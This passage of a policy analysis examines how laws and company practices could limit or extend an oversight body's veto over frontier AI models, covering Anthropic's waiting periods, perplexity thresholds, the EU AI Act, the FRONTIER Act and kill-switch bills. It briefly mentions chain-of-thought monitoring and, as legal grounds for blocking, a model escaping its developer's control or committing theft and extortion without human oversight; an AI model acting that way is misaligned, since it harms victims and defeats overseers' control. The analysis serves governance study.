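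### Anthropic's own delays

Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of the waiting period. For two weeks after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. It may still use the model for safety and security work if it has found the model safe to use internally.

Anthropic also moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and to improve its alignment. Small-scale research continued. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that no safety incident caused the delay, and that Anthropic used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 internal security issues. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied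 with its progress by January.

These measures show that a developer can impose such delays on itself, but they give no one else a veto. Anthropic decides when each delay ends, and Amodei calls them experiments, not permanent commitments. The delays do hold Anthropic back. Amodei described six weeks as "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR, which reviewed Anthropic's data and interviewed its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as in 2025, largely with the help of AI. Two weeks without the newest model therefore slows the work that AI has sped up most.

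Häggström thinks the 14 days are absurdly inadequate. He calculates that if six more generations of models lead to a system that nobody can stop, the waits would delay it by at most 6 × 14 = 84 days. He assumes that research stops during each wait, whereas Gould and Bostock assume it continues and estimate a delay of only 37 days. In his September essay, Amodei had spoken of an extra year or two. Even his 60-day proposal falls far short of that on Gould and Bostock's estimate, so anyone who shares his aim has a reason to want longer waits and an agency with the power to extend them.

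### Pachocki's thresholds and OpenAI's safety cases

On 22 November, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits and not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. He wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower scores mean better predictions.

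The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's scores on data from its internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model that began solving open mathematical problems about 0.76. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability assigned to the correct token rose from 37 percent at 0.99 to 47 percent at 0.76. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" between about 0.70 and 0.68, where that probability would be close to 50 percent.

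Such a score suits a veto over training because developers track it during the run and can stop when it reaches the limit. Tests of dangerous abilities may come too late to stop the run. But Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any particular task and that companies use different data, so a regulator could know that a run had reached the limit without knowing whether the model was dangerous.

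Pachocki didn't set a first limit. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that he also didn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. His example of a milestone was a successor to the tools that monitor a model's chain of thought. Whoever verifies the milestone would hold the veto. If every developer had to agree that the industry had reached it, each would have a veto, and a company that was behind could hold back the leader by saying that monitoring wasn't good enough yet.

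OpenAI had proposed in September that safety cases should precede frontier training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. The developer has to make this argument, and the run can't start until it is accepted. This is an internal check if the company's own managers judge the case. But a regulator that never says what a good case contains can keep rejecting cases until the developer submits the training plan the regulator wants.

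### When a waiting period becomes a veto

A fixed waiting period gives an agency no bargaining power. The developer loses 60 days whatever it does, so it has no reason to change its plans to please the agency. An agency that can extend or shorten the wait does have bargaining power, because it can make the length of the delay depend on what the developer does.

Suppose a new model gives a developer a research advantage for 180 days, until rivals match it, and each day is worth the same. A 60-day wait leaves 120 days of advantage.

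| Extensions the agency may order | Most days the developer can lose | Share of the remaining advantage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% |
| One of 30 days | 30 | 25% |
| Two of 30 days | 60 | 50% |
| No limit | 120 | 100% |

The last column also shows the most a developer would give up to avoid the extensions. With one extension, it might accept changes that took away a quarter of its remaining advantage. With no limit on extensions, it might accept almost any change that still left it slightly better off than if it never used the model for research. The waiting period is then a repeated veto, since the developer needs the agency's consent every 30 days and, by default, can't use the model for research.

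Even so, unlimited extensions don't guarantee command. As in bargaining over releases, the developer's losses from delay help the agency most if it can also name the changes that would end the wait. Those losses can be large. In a passage about releases that Willison (2026) quoted in June, the policy analyst Dean Ball argued that companies recover the cost of a frontier model in the few months before competitors catch up, and that every week of delay shortens that period.

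To keep the waiting period only a delay, a law would have to cap its total length, after which the developer could use the model unless the agency formally decided to block it. The law would also have to list in advance the grounds for extending the period, and tie them to what the agency still needs to find out. For example, the agency could ask for more time because tests of the model's hacking abilities aren't finished, but not because it thinks the developer should have used a different training method, since that would turn a request for time into a demand about design.

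If the law limits how long a review can take, the developer has a reason to withhold information until time runs out. The law could pause the time limit while the developer fails to answer a request, but then an agency could delay the developer indefinitely by asking for one more document every month. The law would therefore need to include a fixed list of the information the agency can require, or let a court decide whether a request is reasonable.

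American lawmakers have recently tackled similar delays in construction and energy. National Law Review's *Diving into BAAJA* (2026) describes an act that Congress passed on 1 December to speed up federal permits. The act sets deadlines for agencies and, in disputes over permits already granted, requires the agency to prove that it had a lawful reason to interfere. In certain energy cases, applicants can sue over a permit more than 60 days late if the delay is part of a pattern of unequal treatment. Unequal treatment would matter for AI too, because delaying one company while its rival went ahead could do much more harm than delaying both equally.

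Copying all of this would be a mistake, because a late permit for a power line mostly costs money, whereas letting a dangerous model help design its successor may be impossible to undo. So the agency should keep a separate power to block a model's use after the maximum wait. But if it could use that power on mere suspicion, the maximum would protect nobody, because the developer would go on making concessions after day 90 for the same reason as before.

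## Rules that limit or extend an oversight body's veto

A law that lets an agency block AI models also has to specify when the agency may do so, for how long and with whose permission. These rules largely determine whether the agency can only stop dangerous models or can also use the threat of a block to bargain over ordinary ones.

### Existing and proposed powers

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission broad legal power over general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*. The official text in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93* allows the Commission to "request" that a company obey its duties under the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The power is stronger than "request" suggests, because a company that ignores a request can be fined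 under Article 101 up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can veto a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could also require safety measures.

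The US government has much less formal power. The presidential order of June 2026 is voluntary for companies and gives officials no right to refuse a release. Several members of Congress want to go further. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep a way to shut their systems down, and a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September, which would permanently ban superintelligence. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an older Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal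 that would make developers submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before release.

Two further drafts have no official text. In September, Senate negotiators discussed a power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Anthropic has privately shown lawmakers its own bill, which CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarise.

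In the table, a dash marks a point that public accounts leave open.

| Power | Status | Who proposes | If the body does nothing | Can it refuse again? | Can it order changes? | Who reviews it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Company body, with powers agreed with two states | OpenAI's managers | Release goes ahead | Yes | Yes | The foundation's board |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary | Developer | Release goes ahead | It can't refuse | No | Nothing to review |
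| AI Act, Article 93 | Law in the EU | Developer | Model stays on the market | Yes | Yes | EU courts |
| Senate draft of September 2026 | Unpublished draft | Developer | – | – | – | Federal court |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Private draft | Developer | Model stays available | – | Suspension only | A federal judge decides first |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Developer | Model stays available | – | Shutdown | – |
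| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Developer | Model stays available | Yes, on new facts or a new finding | Yes, within limits | Commerce Department hearing, then federal court |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Announced | Nobody | Ban stays in place | No approvals to refuse | No | – |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Bill of 2025 | Developer | No release until the developer complies | – | – | – |

In most of these arrangements, the developer may release a model unless somebody blocks it. The default therefore starts at 1 (release), and a blocking order changes it to 0 (no release), as the June order did for Fable 5. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the default starts at 0. As reported, the bill makes release depend on the developer taking part in the tests and handing over information, which doesn't give the oversight body a right to refuse a model on its merits.

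None of the American bills is close to becoming law. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported a standstill in late September. President Trump has suggested he wouldn't sign new rules for AI, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Trahan is now reworking the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The details below are from the July version of the act.

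### A closed list of grounds

A law can limit the grounds for a veto. CNA reported that under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk that it would cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure over 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

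Suppose such risks arise only when a release goes above 0.7. The oversight body can refuse 0.8 but must allow 0.7, even though it prefers 0.3. If its preference shifted to 0.2, the release would still be at 0.7, because the legal threshold now determines the release instead of the body's preference.

The table compares two bodies that want 0.3 when the default is no release. One would accept a final offer of 0.6. The other has convinced the developer that it will hold out for 0.3.

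| The body may refuse only above | Release if it would give in | Release if it would hold out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no limit on grounds) | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

A line at 0.4 does not affect the body that would have given in, but it prevents the firmer body from getting its ideal point. A closed list is therefore a targeted remedy for command.

However, the list may leave out a real danger. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures of $1 billion and 50 people but also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as theft and extortion that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) had named a fourth danger, automated research that speeds up the others, but this isn't in the reported list in Anthropic's draft bill.

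Thresholds also leave gaps. The FRONTIER Act counts harm from a single incident, so a model that carried out 1,000 separate thefts of $2 million each might never meet the threshold, despite $2 billion in losses. Baker Botts points out that none of the incidents AI companies recently disclosed caused damage or deaths on the scale Anthropic's draft requires. Because the test is based on risk, the government could act before a disaster, but it would have to show that unprecedented harm was imminent.

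Anthropic also suggested a stricter option, "cabined discretion", in which the agency may not act on its own assessment of risk at all. It could act only if:

- required reports or evaluations were missing;
- the evaluator was unqualified or not independent;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's risk assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe.

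The most important judgement would then move from the agency to the evaluator. Under Anthropic's draft bill, developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that wants to keep a client would still have a reason to be lenient. The framework proposes that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in important cases, which would help.

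The list also restricts the agency less than it appears to. An agency that wanted a concession could turn "too little time" into a general power to delay by repeatedly finding that the evaluator needed another month, although it could never give its real reason.

A limit on grounds also fails if officials can use a different law. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Companies could sue to stop any other action taken on that ground. But an order based on something else, such as fear of Chinese access, might fall outside this rule. Officials could therefore still use export controls to restrict a model, unless a court found that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

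The FRONTIER Act and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill also stop the agency from extending its own reach. Both cover models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials may raise this threshold by regulation, but the bill gives them no power to lower it. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but only Congress could approve it. If better methods allow developers to train dangerous models with fewer operations than the threshold, neither agency could regulate them without new legislation.

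### Written reasons

An order without reasons helps an oversight body because the developer has to guess what the body would accept, as Anthropic did after the June letter.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a commerce secretary issuing an order would have to describe the practices that create the danger and state the criteria for lifting the order. For a final order, the secretary would also have to give the facts and main reasons behind it. The secretary would have to lift the order once the developer met those criteria, so the developer would know from the order which versions the government will accept.

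Suppose the secretary suspends a release at 0.6 because a filter is weak, and the criteria ask only for a filter that stops a known attack. Once the developer supplies it, the secretary has to allow 0.6 again and can't use the same order to ask for 0.5. But a secretary who wants 0.3 could write criteria that only a release at 0.3 would meet. Requiring reasons doesn't prevent this unless somebody checks that the criteria match the danger. To address this, the bill also requires the secretary to lift an order once the imminent risk has gone, even if the developer hasn't met the criteria.

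Its rule on technical evidence has a loophole. If the secretary has published methods for judging such risks, a finding must include an assessment that applies them. A secretary who publishes no methods avoids this duty, and so has a reason to leave the standard vague.

Writing reasons takes time, and a detailed explanation of a model's weakness can help attackers. The bill lets the secretary act first on a preliminary basis and remove sensitive details from published orders. These exceptions are sensible, but with them the public may know least about an order when the developer is under the most pressure.

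### Permission from a judge

Under Anthropic's draft, the commerce secretary's department couldn't suspend a model itself. It would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C.

The two sides can still settle before the judge decides, and the likely ruling affects the terms. Let *p* be the chance that the judge blocks the model completely, and suppose the developer otherwise releases it at 1. The developer expects an average release of 1 − *p*, so it accepts any settlement at least that high. The agency wants 0.3, so it ends up 0.3 away from that if it wins and 0.7 away if it loses, for an average distance of 0.3*p* + 0.7(1 − *p*) = 0.7 − 0.4*p*. It therefore accepts any settlement up to 0.3 + 0.7 − 0.4*p*, or 1 − 0.4*p*.

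| Chance that the judge blocks the model | Settlement if the developer makes the final offer | Settlement if the agency makes it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 40% | 0.84 | 0.6 |
| 80% | 0.68 | 0.3 |
| 100% | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The bottom row is the same as for an ordinary veto with a default of 0. An agency with a weak case can't get near 0.3 even if it makes the final offer. But with an 80 percent chance of winning, it can get exactly what it wants, and if its preferences changed, it could still get what it wanted within the range the developer would accept. Requiring a judge's order therefore limits command mainly by making weak threats less useful.

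The legal test matters as much as the judge. Evidence might show a "serious risk" but fall well short of showing an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage. CNA reported that Anthropic used the phrase "serious risk" in an October letter to California's governor. In the example, a test that lowered the chance of success from 80 to 40 percent would raise the agency's best settlement from 0.3 to 0.6.

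Someone also has to bear the consequences of delay while the court decides. Under Anthropic's draft, the government has to ask the court before acting, so a dangerous model could stay in use while it waits. Anthropic's framework raises the option of temporary measures for imminent risks, which would end after a set period unless a court upheld them.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary's order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, and a lawsuit doesn't automatically suspend it. A court could set aside a final order only if the order was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. A judge who thought the secretary was probably wrong, but not unreasonable, would have to leave the order in place.

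This difference explains much of the disagreement over how strong Anthropic's draft is. CNA reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. The weaker bill protects better against an official with an agenda, but worse against a model that can do serious damage in a week. Judges also have no special ability to evaluate models. A judge who can't follow the evidence may defer to the agency or demand proof that nobody can give, and neither response makes the decision more accurate.

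The Senate negotiators hadn't settled what role the courts would play. Stan describes a right for companies to challenge a decision afterwards, and Reuters reported that negotiators were also debating whether to involve courts when the government wants to block a release.

### Deadlines and orders that lapse

A law can allow a release to go ahead if the oversight body misses a deadline, as American law did for new drugs between 1938 and 1962. The body can then no longer win concessions just by delaying a decision, because to block the release it has to issue a refusal and defend it.

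A deadline for vetoes is hardest on oversight bodies that are short of staff. Suppose an agency can properly examine two models in 60 days and receives five. If developers need its approval to release, three of them must wait for reasons unrelated to their models. If silence counts as consent once the 60 days are up, three models are released unexamined. A cautious agency might instead refuse all three on the last day, which would bring back the delay the deadline was meant to prevent.

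The FRONTIER Act has no review before release, but it puts time limits on the secretary's orders. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time after making a new finding on the current facts. The bill doesn't cap the number of renewals.

Even the short period matters for a commercial model. Suppose a model earns the same amount each day for 180 days, after which rivals catch up. A 45-day order costs the developer 25 percent of those earnings. If a final order follows immediately, the loss rises to 135 days, or 75 percent, and a single full renewal eliminates the rest. A developer facing this might accept a large cut in the release to have the order lifted early.

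The developer can ask for a hearing within ten days of receiving a provisional order, and the department has another 30 days to rule. The department has to show adequate evidence, but the secretary may choose the hearing officer. Courts can't review the provisional order until there is a final one, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional.

The restrictions on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. Under the bill, an order of that length could have ended before any court was able to judge the evidence. Anthropic would have had a stated basis for the order, criteria for ending it and a right to a hearing, all improvements on the June letter. But if the company had been losing customers quickly, it would probably still have settled.

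### A cap on rejections

The Catholic monarchs of Austria, France and Spain each once claimed a customary right to veto one candidate per papal election, through a cardinal who announced the objection. The cardinals could still elect another candidate the monarch disliked.

In 1823, Austria excluded Antonio Severoli. His conservative faction then turned to Annibale della Genga, who became Pope Leo XII, and Austria had no exclusion left to use against him. In 1903, Austria excluded Mariano Rampolla, though historians disagree about whether he would have won anyway. The cardinals chose Giuseppe Sarto, who as Pius X abolished the practice the following year.

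A monarch who could exclude only one candidate could block an especially unwelcome one, but had little influence over who was chosen instead, because there were dozens of other cardinals. As in the example with five sets of release terms, each permitted rejection moves the outcome at most one place down the proposer's list.

The same cap would work badly for AI models, because a developer could resubmit a rejected model the next day with slight changes, which wasn't possible with a rejected cardinal. A body with one rejection would also have to decide whether to use it now or save it for a worse model. Once it had used its rejection, it would have to let the next model through, however dangerous.

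Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary may not issue a new provisional order against the same or substantially similar activity unless the facts are materially different. This stops the secretary from restarting the 45-day period whenever it runs out, but still allows a response to a new danger. It is a better rule than a cap on the number of orders, although officials may find it easy to describe old facts in new ways.

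### Leaving the remedy to the developer

A law could let the oversight body say what is wrong with a model but forbid it from saying how to fix the problem. For example, if a model gave dangerous help to a few users and any of three remedies would remove the danger, the body could identify the danger but not say which remedy to use.

| Remedy | Resulting release |
|---|---|
| Vet every customer | 0.4 |
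| Switch off some functions | 0.6 |
| Monitor use more closely | 0.8 |

An oversight body that wants 0.3 will choose vetting if it can prescribe the remedy. If the developer chooses the remedy instead, it will offer closer monitoring, which gives a release twice as large.

A ban on naming remedies only works if the body must also accept any remedy that removes the danger. Otherwise the body can reject monitoring, reject the removal of some functions, and wait for the developer to propose vetting, thereby selecting the remedy without naming it. The ban is therefore nearly useless without a closed list of grounds for a veto and someone outside the body to enforce it.

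It could also make the developer waste weeks looking for a fix that the body already knows, perhaps because another company has made the same change. Officials and engineers would probably talk anyway, and a court would find it harder to check private advice than advice in an order.

The FRONTIER Act takes nearly the opposite approach. If a change by the developer could remove the danger, the secretary's order must describe that change. But the secretary must also lift the order once the risk is gone, so the developer could in principle use a different remedy. In the example, the order might name customer vetting, and the developer could set up monitoring instead and ask the secretary to end the order. The order therefore guides the developer without requiring one solution, as long as the secretary judges the alternative honestly or a court can intervene.

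### Powers that go beyond refusal

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask for specific measures to reduce a risk. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may first open a "structured dialogue" in which the developer can offer commitments. The Commission can then make those commitments binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action.

The developer drafts these commitments, but the strength of judicial review matters more than who drafts them. If the Commission could lawfully impose 0.3 after rejecting the commitments, it has no reason to accept 0.5, and the developer can do no better than 0.3. The Commission then gets its ideal point because it controls what happens if the talks fail. But if both sides expect the courts to allow nothing stricter than 0.5, the developer can hold out for 0.5.

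A request to reduce a risk requires an evaluation that has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about it. Under *Article 92* (AI Act Service Desk), the AI Office can carry out such evaluations, appoint independent experts and ask for access to a model, including its source code. Article 93 doesn't require an evaluation before a model is withdrawn, only that withdrawal, like any measure, be "necessary and appropriate". An official could therefore mention withdrawal early in the talks to get a smaller concession without completing an evaluation. Courts would probably want strong evidence for a withdrawal, so the threat is weaker than the text suggests.

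The AI Kill Switch Act would give officials a cruder power. CNA reported that they could order companies to shut down models that put human life or the economy at risk. Suppose a model is on sale at 0.6, and a body that wants 0.3 can only leave it there or shut it down, which moves it to 0. Both options are 0.3 away from the body's ideal point, so it gains nothing by shutting the model down. If it can instead cut off particular customers, it can bring the release down to 0.3.

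In its letter to California, Anthropic opposed switches that shut down entire models and preferred targeted action, such as disabling one AI agent or cutting off one customer. It argued that targeted action would be more effective, and for safety it may well be right. But targeted action is also easier to use for steering, because the oversight body can block the part of a release it dislikes without giving up the part it likes.

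The FRONTIER Act would give the secretary such a tool. An order could apply to particular people, uses or means of access, or only to versions without specified safeguards. An order that restricts every version lacking a certain filter has the same effect as approval on condition that the developer adds the filter. But an order must address an imminent catastrophic risk, and the secretary must lift any part that is no longer needed.

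Independent evaluators would also shape models under this bill. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed evaluator, which would report at least every six months and recommend corrections. The developer could decline them, but it would have to report its response to the government, along with the evaluator's opinion of that response. An evaluator could lose its licence if a model it verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction. This gives the evaluator a reason to recommend too many changes, which partly offsets its reason to please the developer that pays it, though nobody knows which incentive would be stronger.

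A body gains still more power if it can hold back one model to get changes in another. Anthropic's framework would allow a ban on releasing further models until a developer corrects its violations. Suppose an old model will earn another $1 billion and the next one $5 billion. A developer threatened with losing the next model would rather withdraw the old one than fight. Under the framework, agencies should also treat companies consistently, and Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, calls for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Such protection matters most where an agency can choose which of a company's products to hold back.

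### Is a limited veto strong enough to protect people?

The main objection to these limits is that, in preventing an oversight body from steering development, they may also make its veto too weak to stop unsafe models. If every refusal covers only one exact version, a developer can keep submitting small variations of an unsafe model. Suppose reviewers miss the danger 10 percent of the time and each review is independent. After 10 submissions, the chance that at least one version has passed is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65 percent. After 20, it is about 88 percent.

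Real reviews wouldn't be fully independent, since reviewers remember what they found last time. But the example shows that repetition can also benefit the developer. Unlimited refusals let an oversight body hold out for the terms it wants, but if submissions are also unlimited, the developer can keep resubmitting until the reviewers make a mistake.

The best way to handle repeated submissions of the same danger is to limit them rather than give the body more discretion. An order blocking a model under the FRONTIER Act would also cover modified versions, including those the developer has fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model, unless the order says otherwise. The developer could apply to have the order lifted and would get an answer within 14 days. If it applied again without new facts, the secretary could reject the application without a full review. The government could then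 block a whole family of unsafe versions without gaining any right to choose among the safe ones.

This solution gives the body some extra power, because an order would also cover later models trained "in substantial part" on the blocked model's outputs. Developers often use one model to produce training data for the next, so an order against a single model could hold up its successors. A secretary could offer to exempt a successor in return for concessions unrelated to the original danger. A court would need to check the connection between the models, and a law could require the secretary to release any successor that the developer shows is free of the original problem.

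Legal powers also achieve little without people who can test models. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, argues that if reviewers can't block a release and their deadline can lapse, they can bind developers only as far as their own capacity allows. When the office is small and has a large backlog, a company can wait for the deadline to pass, even if it has promised to cooperate.

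Third Way, another think tank, argues for review that is mandatory but time-bound, so that a developer can't skip it and an agency can't delay it indefinitely. This would work well if the agency could finish its tests in time, and could still go to a judge if it found an imminent danger after the deadline. If the agency had too few testers, a short deadline would let unexamined models through, and a long one would let the agency use the threat of a longer delay to bargain. Funding more testers would therefore do more to improve safety and restrain the agency than extending the deadline by a month.
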